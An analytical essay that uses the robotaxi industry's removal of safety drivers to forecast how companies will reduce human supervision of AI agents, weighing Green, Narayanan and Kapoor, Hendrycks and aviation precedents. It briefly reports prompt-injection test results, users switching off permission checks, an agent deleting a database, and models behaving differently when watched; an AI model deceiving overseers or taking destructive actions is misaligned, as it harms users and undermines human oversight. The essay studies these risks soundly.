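Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that the evidence suggests they do badly, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Such a requirement can make a faulty system seem acceptable. It can also shift responsibility from the agency that chose the system to the employee who approved its output. That employee becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

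Anthropic's experiment with planted commands supports Green's doubts, since its testers could have rejected every dangerous command but approved most of them. These testers could satisfy a law that only required a person to approve each command, and such a law would let a company say that a human had authorised the damage.

Blaming the human supervisor can save a company much more money when the supervisor is a customer rather than an employee. An employer generally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, so blaming a remote assistant may protect the company's reputation without reducing the damages it owes. In the Benavides case, where the supervisor was a customer, Tesla did not have to pay two-thirds of the compensation. Companies therefore have a stronger financial reason to keep a nominal supervisor when that person is an unpaid driver or user.

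One reply to Green is that a law can specify what makes oversight work. Article 26 requires overseers to have training and authority, and Utah's draft law would also exclude reviews by clinicians who have too little time or information. A lighter workload can help too, as it did at Vercel, though reviewers there still approved some high-risk changes with little scrutiny.

Training and time are worth requiring, but they do not guarantee that a supervisor catches errors. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit that evidence to public review, before it adopts an algorithm. For AI agents, a company could plant harmless test errors, as Anthropic did, and measure how many the supervisor catches. These tests would reveal a supervisor who catches almost nothing, though they would cost more than adding an approval button, and supervisors might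 behave differently if they recognised them.

### Political pledges

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Britain's plan to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

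The American and Chinese governments have also endorsed human control in some form. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November, China said in its account of the meeting that AI should remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

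None of these commitments obliges a company to employ a supervisor. Even if the G20 adopts Burnham's compact, governments would have to turn it into law and decide whether "control" means approving each action, being able to stop the system, or only setting its goals. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. British deployers are therefore unlikely to face a new legal duty of oversight soon.

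## What the robotaxi record predicts for AI agents

The case for expecting AI agents to follow robotaxis has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Constant supervision used up most of what robotaxis could save.
2. Robotaxi companies therefore reduced it.
3. Companies that deploy AI agents face the same arithmetic.
4. They will therefore reduce supervision too.

The best-supported premise is that human supervision is expensive, since a robotaxi with a safety driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi. Whether companies cut supervision for that reason is less clear. Google gave up on supervised driving after its employees stopped watching the road, Uber halved its crews to cover more miles, and Tesla had promised investors driverless rides. But these motives also gave companies reasons to reduce supervision, so the forecast for agents does not depend on wages alone.

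An AI agent's supervisor is often the employee who gave it the job, and the main loss from supervision is the time the agent spends waiting for approval. If the employee is at a desk for 40 of the week's 168 hours, an agent that needs frequent approval can work at most 24% of the time. Without the approvals, it could work about four times as long. A taxi company can hire safety drivers for the night shift, but a colleague who takes over supervising an agent at midnight may not know what the employee wanted. For long jobs, the pressure to remove supervision is therefore probably stronger than it was for robotaxis.

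The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, rather than treating autonomy as an inevitable result of capability. The conclusion is therefore a forecast of what companies will choose under pressure, and a law or a large customer could change that choice.

### Five predictions

If the argument is right, agents should follow robotaxis in five ways. The last column gives the results that would count against each prediction by the end of 2028.

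| Prediction | What happened with robotaxis | What would refute it for agents |
|---|---|---|
| People stop watching constantly and look only when the machine asks | Waymo's remote staff do not watch cars between requests | Most new agent products still need a person's approval for each action |
| Each person covers more machines, and companies keep intervention rates secret | Pony.ai went from 20 cars per remote assistant towards 30; seven companies refused to give Senator Markey their intervention rates | Supervisors' workloads stay flat, or most large developers regularly publish the rates |
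| Companies relax checks that hold up the work | After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo cut back its cars' confirmation requests | Companies with backlogs usually hire reviewers or slow their agents down |
| Companies move supervisors, or replace them with software, before removing them | Pony.ai's operators moved from the driver's seat to a desk in stages | Companies usually go straight from human approval to no check at all |
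| Supervisors return only after visible harm or at an outsider's insistence | Uber put two people back in each car after a fatal crash; PACCAR asked Aurora for an observer | Companies often bring people back because of their own tests, before any harm |

### What agents have done so far

Programmers are already moving from constant watching to supervision on request. Claude Code's auto mode usually involves a person only after its automated check has blocked something. Evidence from outside Anthropic supports this. *AI Agent Autonomy*, published in a software vendor's research newsletter, jellyfishresearch, reports that more than 80% of long-running turns had little supervision, and that the longest-running 0.1% of agents worked for more than an hour.

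The change is much less complete across agents in general. In the sample of nearly a million actions that Anthropic published in February 2026, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. "Involved" is a loose term, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering. Still, if Anthropic repeats the study in 2028 and again finds about 73%, that would count against the prediction. Autonomy has not risen steadily either. Claude Code's longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

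The prediction about staffing and secrecy has held for staffing but not for secrecy. One engineer supervised about 64 copies of Claude during the Bun rewrite, far more than a programmer could follow through permission prompts. But developers of agents have been much more open than robotaxi companies. Anthropic has published how often users interrupt Claude Code and how often its own staff intervene, and OpenAI and Cursor have published how often their agents stop for a person.

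One explanation is that these developers can use the numbers to argue for more autonomy. A robotaxi company that publishes an intervention rate reminds passengers that a "driverless" car needs people, whereas an agent's users already know they are supervising it. Developers may become less open if they start to sell agents as replacements for whole teams. For now, the prediction of secrecy fits the companies that deploy agents better, since few of them publish data like Vercel's review data.

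There is good evidence that people relax checks that hold up work. Vercel dropped compulsory review of low-risk code after changes had been waiting an average of 29 hours. Claude Code users also relaxed checks, without any company policy. Anthropic reports that 62% had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Utah's prescription pilot is a counterexample so far, since doctors were still authorising every renewal after seven months.

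A company can also relax a check because the machine has improved, which would be harmless. The order of events helps distinguish this from commercial pressure. Vercel tested its risk labels on real code changes before it let anything merge without review. Waymo announced fewer confirmation requests three days after the blackout and published no error rate to justify the change.

Where agent developers have removed human approval, they have mostly replaced it with software. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani writes that as people delegate larger tasks, they rely more on evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. That evidence is useful, but it is weaker if the agent also chose which tests to run and which screens to capture.

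Individual users are more willing to skip this intermediate step. A quarter of Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, which takes one setting. A robotaxi company going straight from a safety driver to no supervision would have needed permits in some states and faced the cost of every crash. The prediction about software replacements should therefore apply to companies' defaults, but not to everything their users do.

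The prediction about supervisors returning has the least evidence. Klarna recruited people again after customers received poor service. But after Replit's agent deleted a database, Replit separated test data from live data instead of hiring supervisors. Anthropic restored manual mode for sessions that a script starts, without any reported harm or outside demand. This is only a partial counterexample, because nobody supervises those sessions.

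### How agents differ from cars

Most of the differences between agents and cars make it easier to remove a supervisor, but few of them make it safer.

A car in difficulty can usually pull over, and once stopped it is unlikely to hit anyone. Companies rely on this when the connection to their remote staff fails, although the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that the car may have to find a safe stopping place without guidance. An agent can stop even more easily, and stopping often causes only a delay. This speeds up the removal of human supervisors, because a company can let the agent halt instead of paying someone to watch for trouble.

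An AI agent cannot always stop safely. If it stops halfway through moving customer records, it could leave some of them in neither the old database nor the new one. Deployers will probably be slower to remove supervisors from such jobs, but only if they notice the danger.

A robotaxi does one kind of work, so millions of miles driven in Phoenix are good evidence of how it will perform there. An agent may edit a website one day and issue refunds the next, and its record on one job is little evidence of how it will do the other. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, among others, that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy.

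Suppose one agent always fails at the same tenth of its tasks, and another fails at any task one time in ten. Both are 90% accurate. A company can assign a person to the tasks the first agent gets wrong and let it do the rest unsupervised, but it cannot do this with the second, which might fail at any task. Varied work should therefore slow the removal of supervisors. In practice, a high average accuracy may speed it up, because a developer usually sets one default level of supervision for a whole product, including tasks on which the agent has little record.

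Agents' mistakes can also take much longer to notice. A crash is obvious within seconds, while a wrong figure in a customer's account may go unnoticed until an audit. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs a week and makes an average of one serious error in that time, and errors take six months on average to be noticed. If the company stops reviewing the work and checks for problems after four weeks, the agent will have made about four serious errors, but there is roughly a three in four chance that nobody will have noticed any of them. The trial will then look like a success, which speeds up the removal of human reviewers.

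Crashes are also easier to count than agents' mistakes, although Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* notes that only Waymo publishes enough detail to compare its cars with human drivers. Visible failures make a company respond. Noema reports that after several Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake on highways in June 2026, the company issued a software recall for its whole fleet and stopped highway trips. AI agents have no equivalent of a mile and no agreed definition of a crash. Where nobody demands proof of safety, the lack of a record speeds up the removal of human supervisors. In medicine, where regulators do demand proof, it can slow removal because a company has little to show them.

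*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) warns that agents move fast and can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can cascade. Cascades raise the harm from each error, which should make a supervisor more valuable, but the agent's speed also leaves the supervisor less time to react. If each error does ten times the harm but the catch rate falls from 50% to 5%, the supervisor is worth as much as before, even though the expected harm is far greater.

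Agents are also easier to attack than cars. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 such attacks ten times each. None worked against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts worked against an OpenAI model using a version of Auto-review that OpenAI has since replaced. Even with Claude Code's permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded, so most of the protection came from the models rather than the checks. Users may never see the page that contains the attack, so a permission prompt gives them little chance of stopping it. This is a reasonable argument for replacing human approval with software, as long as developers keep testing against new attacks.

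Finally, an AI model may behave differently if it detects that someone is watching, whereas a robotaxi's software has no obvious reason to drive better when an employee is in the back seat. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have seen some deception in leading models, but they consider it an engineering problem and a standard part of safety testing.

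A good record under supervision could be misleading if the model behaves worse when unsupervised. After 10,000 supervised jobs without a serious error, a company could normally be fairly sure that the true rate of serious errors was below one in 3,300, but that limit would not apply to the unsupervised jobs. The company would be more likely to remove its supervisors on the strength of a misleading record. It could protect itself by secretly reviewing a random sample of the work afterwards.

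### Whether the market punishes carelessness

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025) makes the best case against a gloomy reading of the robotaxi record. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as American meatpackers, steamboat operators and clothing manufacturers once did. They explain that companies did this because other people bore the cost, and stopped once regulation made companies pay for poor safety.

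Self-driving cars are their main modern example. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and became the leader. Cruise expanded aggressively, had worse safety results and closed. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax culture, and the company had to sell it. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulators' scrutiny. They write that "Market success has been strongly correlated with safety," and think safety caused much of the success. The threat of losing a licence helped keep companies careful, even though regulation was fairly light.

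They also expect people to stop approving every action. In their view, such supervision removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person becomes a "rubber stamp" or the product loses to a less safe rival. But they see other forms of human control. Companies can audit a system before and during its use, monitor it for unusual behaviour, limit its access, make its actions reversible and have it stop automatically when something goes wrong.

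They predict that a growing share of human work will involve controlling AI, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. This could happen even if each machine has fewer supervisors. For example, if a robotaxi fleet grows tenfold while the number of cars per remote worker doubles, the company needs five times as many remote workers.

This account fits Cruise well, because losing its permits hurt it far more than paying damages did. The wider correlation between safety and commercial success is less persuasive because there are so few companies. Among Waymo, Cruise and Uber, the safest had a one-in-three chance of coming out ahead by luck alone. Waymo also had Alphabet's money, which could explain both its patience and its survival. Tesla's outcome is still unsettled. The company has removed its safety monitors and kept expanding, so the decision has not yet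 hurt it much commercially.

Waymo also removed its safety drivers, but it took longer and gathered more evidence. Its success therefore does not show that the market rewards companies for keeping supervisors. If agents follow the same course, the market might reward companies that remove supervisors carefully over those that do so carelessly, but supervisors would lose their jobs either way.

IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* draws a less reassuring lesson from the same industry. It argues that human error has moved from driving to writing the software, where it is much harder to correct, and that companies will cut corners without enough regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that rules are needed, but they disagree with the article mainly about how well light regulation has worked.

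They also give social media as a counterexample. Companies competed to make their recommendation algorithms more compelling, and neither the market nor regulators did much to stop the harm. It is fairly easy to blame a crash on a car but very hard to blame a teenager's distress on an algorithm. They say some uses of AI will be more like transport and others more like social media.

A customer knows whom to blame when an AI agent deletes their database, but may never connect the agent to a theft that exploits a security flaw it introduced a year earlier. The market should therefore protect customers reasonably well from sudden, obvious failures and poorly from slow or hidden ones.

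In 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor saw no examples of AI being adopted in consequential tasks so quickly that regulators would have too little time to intervene. That is less reassuring now that auto mode has become Claude Code's default, about six months after its first preview. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that society can still influence AI when companies deploy it, and that controlling AI does not require solving the problem of giving it the right goals. They are right that a sandbox can work however the agent inside it behaves. But network access and other permissions make an agent more useful as well as more dangerous, so companies have a commercial reason to loosen the sandbox too.

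*Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the less reckless AI companies are not on top of the problem either, and that observers judge them relative to their competitors. The most careful company can win in the market and still not be careful enough. Waymo can compare itself with human drivers as well as with Cruise, but most deployers of agents have no benchmark like human drivers.

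The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. If so, the history of steamboats and the record of robotaxis are both poor guides to AI, which weakens the five predictions as well as Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to them.

### Competition between careful and careless companies

Other researchers expect competition to overwhelm these safeguards. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes strong pressures to hand control to AI and reduce human oversight despite the potential harms. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks explains how this could happen. People check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years without needing to correct it, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency." In his account, companies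 that resist this change lose to their competitors.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some types spread faster than others. He applies this mainly to AI systems, but it can also apply to ways of supervising them. Companies supervise to different degrees, they keep or copy practices that seem to work, and companies that supervise less may grow faster. Supervision can therefore decline across an industry even if no executive decides that safety is unimportant.

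A simple condition shows when this would happen. Suppose careless companies grow faster than careful ones by a fraction g each year, but each has a probability f of failing in any year because of its carelessness. On average, they gain ground only while

(1 + g)(1 − f) > 1

If careless companies grow 5% faster, a failure rate of about 4.8% a year cancels their advantage. If they grow 25% faster, the rate must be 20%. Hendrycks can therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the mechanism and disagree with them about the numbers. The failures must also come soon enough, because a careless company that takes ten years to fail could first drive its careful rivals out of business.

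Hendrycks uses the history of AI research to argue that competition already erodes safety. The chess computer Deep Blue followed rules its designers could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and other games, was stronger but much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence about companies that have to pay for injuries, because a bad chess move hurts nobody. Hendrycks himself includes regulation among the possible remedies.

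*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole societies. Its authors expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They also doubt that such oversight would work, because AI will do too much too quickly for people to follow. Meanwhile, they predict, companies and workers will stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, leaving fewer people able to check the AI's work.

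One argument against trusting regulators is that companies can use the wealth they gain from automation to influence governments and public opinion. The evidence from robotaxis is mixed. California's governor vetoed two bills that would have kept people in heavy self-driving vehicles, but the state later gave its regulators more power to restrict fleets.

The robotaxi record cannot test the wider claim that humanity could permanently lose control of its economy, culture and governments, because removing a safety driver does not take away passengers' money, votes or ability to sue. The record bears only on the narrower claim about competition between companies.

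Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for counting only the feedback that makes the problem worse. People notice technological change, interpret it and organise against it, so the process can slow down or reverse. The Teamsters' lawsuits and San Francisco's demands for tougher rules are examples of this response to robotaxis. The criticism is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that they might not manage it because losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist in others.

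Jedlička also discusses self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail by causing customers to withdraw their money. A forecast that everyone will remove supervisors could similarly fulfil itself by persuading a cautious company that it will fall behind if it waits. It could also provoke unions and voters into preventing the change. Either reaction would make the robotaxi record a less reliable guide, because agent companies and their opponents have both seen what happened with robotaxis.

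### Lift operators, flight engineers and second pilots

Other occupations, such as lift operator, provide a rough check on whether the pattern is peculiar to robotaxis. Push-button lifts existed by about 1900, but large office buildings kept employing operators for roughly another 50 years. A strike by New York's operators in 1945 forced office workers to climb long flights of stairs and gave landlords another reason to automate. Door interlocks and automatic levelling took over much of the operator's safety work. Passengers can now reach someone elsewhere by alarm button or telephone, a form of supervision on request.

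This fits the predictions well, and removing lift operators seems to have done little harm. But few jobs for agents are as simple as running a lift, which travels along one fixed path, has brakes that hold it when something fails, and has doors that keep people out of the way.

Flight engineers are a closer comparison because monitoring was a large part of their work. On early jet airliners, a third crew member watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Computers and better displays gradually took over this work. In 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of airliners, although the pilots' union had argued for three crew members. Airlines mostly phased out flight engineers by replacing older aircraft with ones designed for two pilots. Software replaced the supervisor, as the predictions would suggest, but only after an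 outside body had examined the evidence.

The second pilot has been much harder to remove. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, studied one proposal to let a single pilot fly the whole journey and a milder one to leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rested. After surveys, workshops and flight simulator tests, the researchers concluded that they could not sufficiently show that even the milder proposal was as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

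Their concerns included a pilot falling ill or asleep, the grogginess of one who has just woken up, the loss of cross-checks between colleagues, and what happens when the only pilot at the controls needs the toilet. EASA says it would reconsider only after data from normal two-pilot flights had proved the benefit of more advanced cockpits.

AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) dates the project to 2021. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reports that the pause followed strong opposition from pilots' unions, and that Airbus would probably continue its own research. The unions had jobs to protect as well as passengers, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced the timing, but EASA's published reasons are about safety.

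The formula for keeping a supervisor also helps explain why airliners still have a second pilot. Suppose the pilot costs an airline $200 an hour, and a crash would kill 150 people, whose lives a regulator values at $10 million each. The second pilot is then worth the cost to society if they prevent at least one such crash every 7.5 million flight hours. The cost comes to $1.33 an hour for each of the 150 passengers, whereas a lone taxi passenger would pay more than 20 times as much for a safety driver on $30 an hour. Agents with access to a power grid or a bank's payment system may be more like airliners than taxis, because one error could do enormous harm and a reviewer would cost little by comparison.

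### How far a few cases can support a forecast

Lift operators and flight engineers are well-known examples of workers replaced by automation. People who still watch machines attract less attention, but leaving them out would make it seem that such jobs always disappear. London's Victoria line, for instance, has run its trains automatically since it opened in 1968, and each cab still has a driver.

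Even if researchers had picked three jobs at random and found the pattern in all three, the true share of jobs that follow it could still be as low as 37%. Counting each robotaxi company as a separate case would add little independent evidence, because Waymo, Cruise and Tesla used related technology, faced some of the same regulators and could learn from one another's mistakes.

The predictions also had an unfair advantage, because they describe what robotaxi companies had already done and much of the evidence about agents was public before the end of 2026. It would be surprising if they didn't fit that evidence. Some of the wording is also loose enough to make the predictions hard to disprove. After almost any return of human supervision, someone could find an earlier incident and call it "visible harm".

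Evidence from 2027 and 2028 will be more informative, especially if researchers agree beforehand on what counts as an intervention or a serious incident. They could also list occupations that involve watching machines before checking which ones survived. Including nuclear control rooms, automated metros and intensive care units would help avoid a list biased towards jobs that disappeared.
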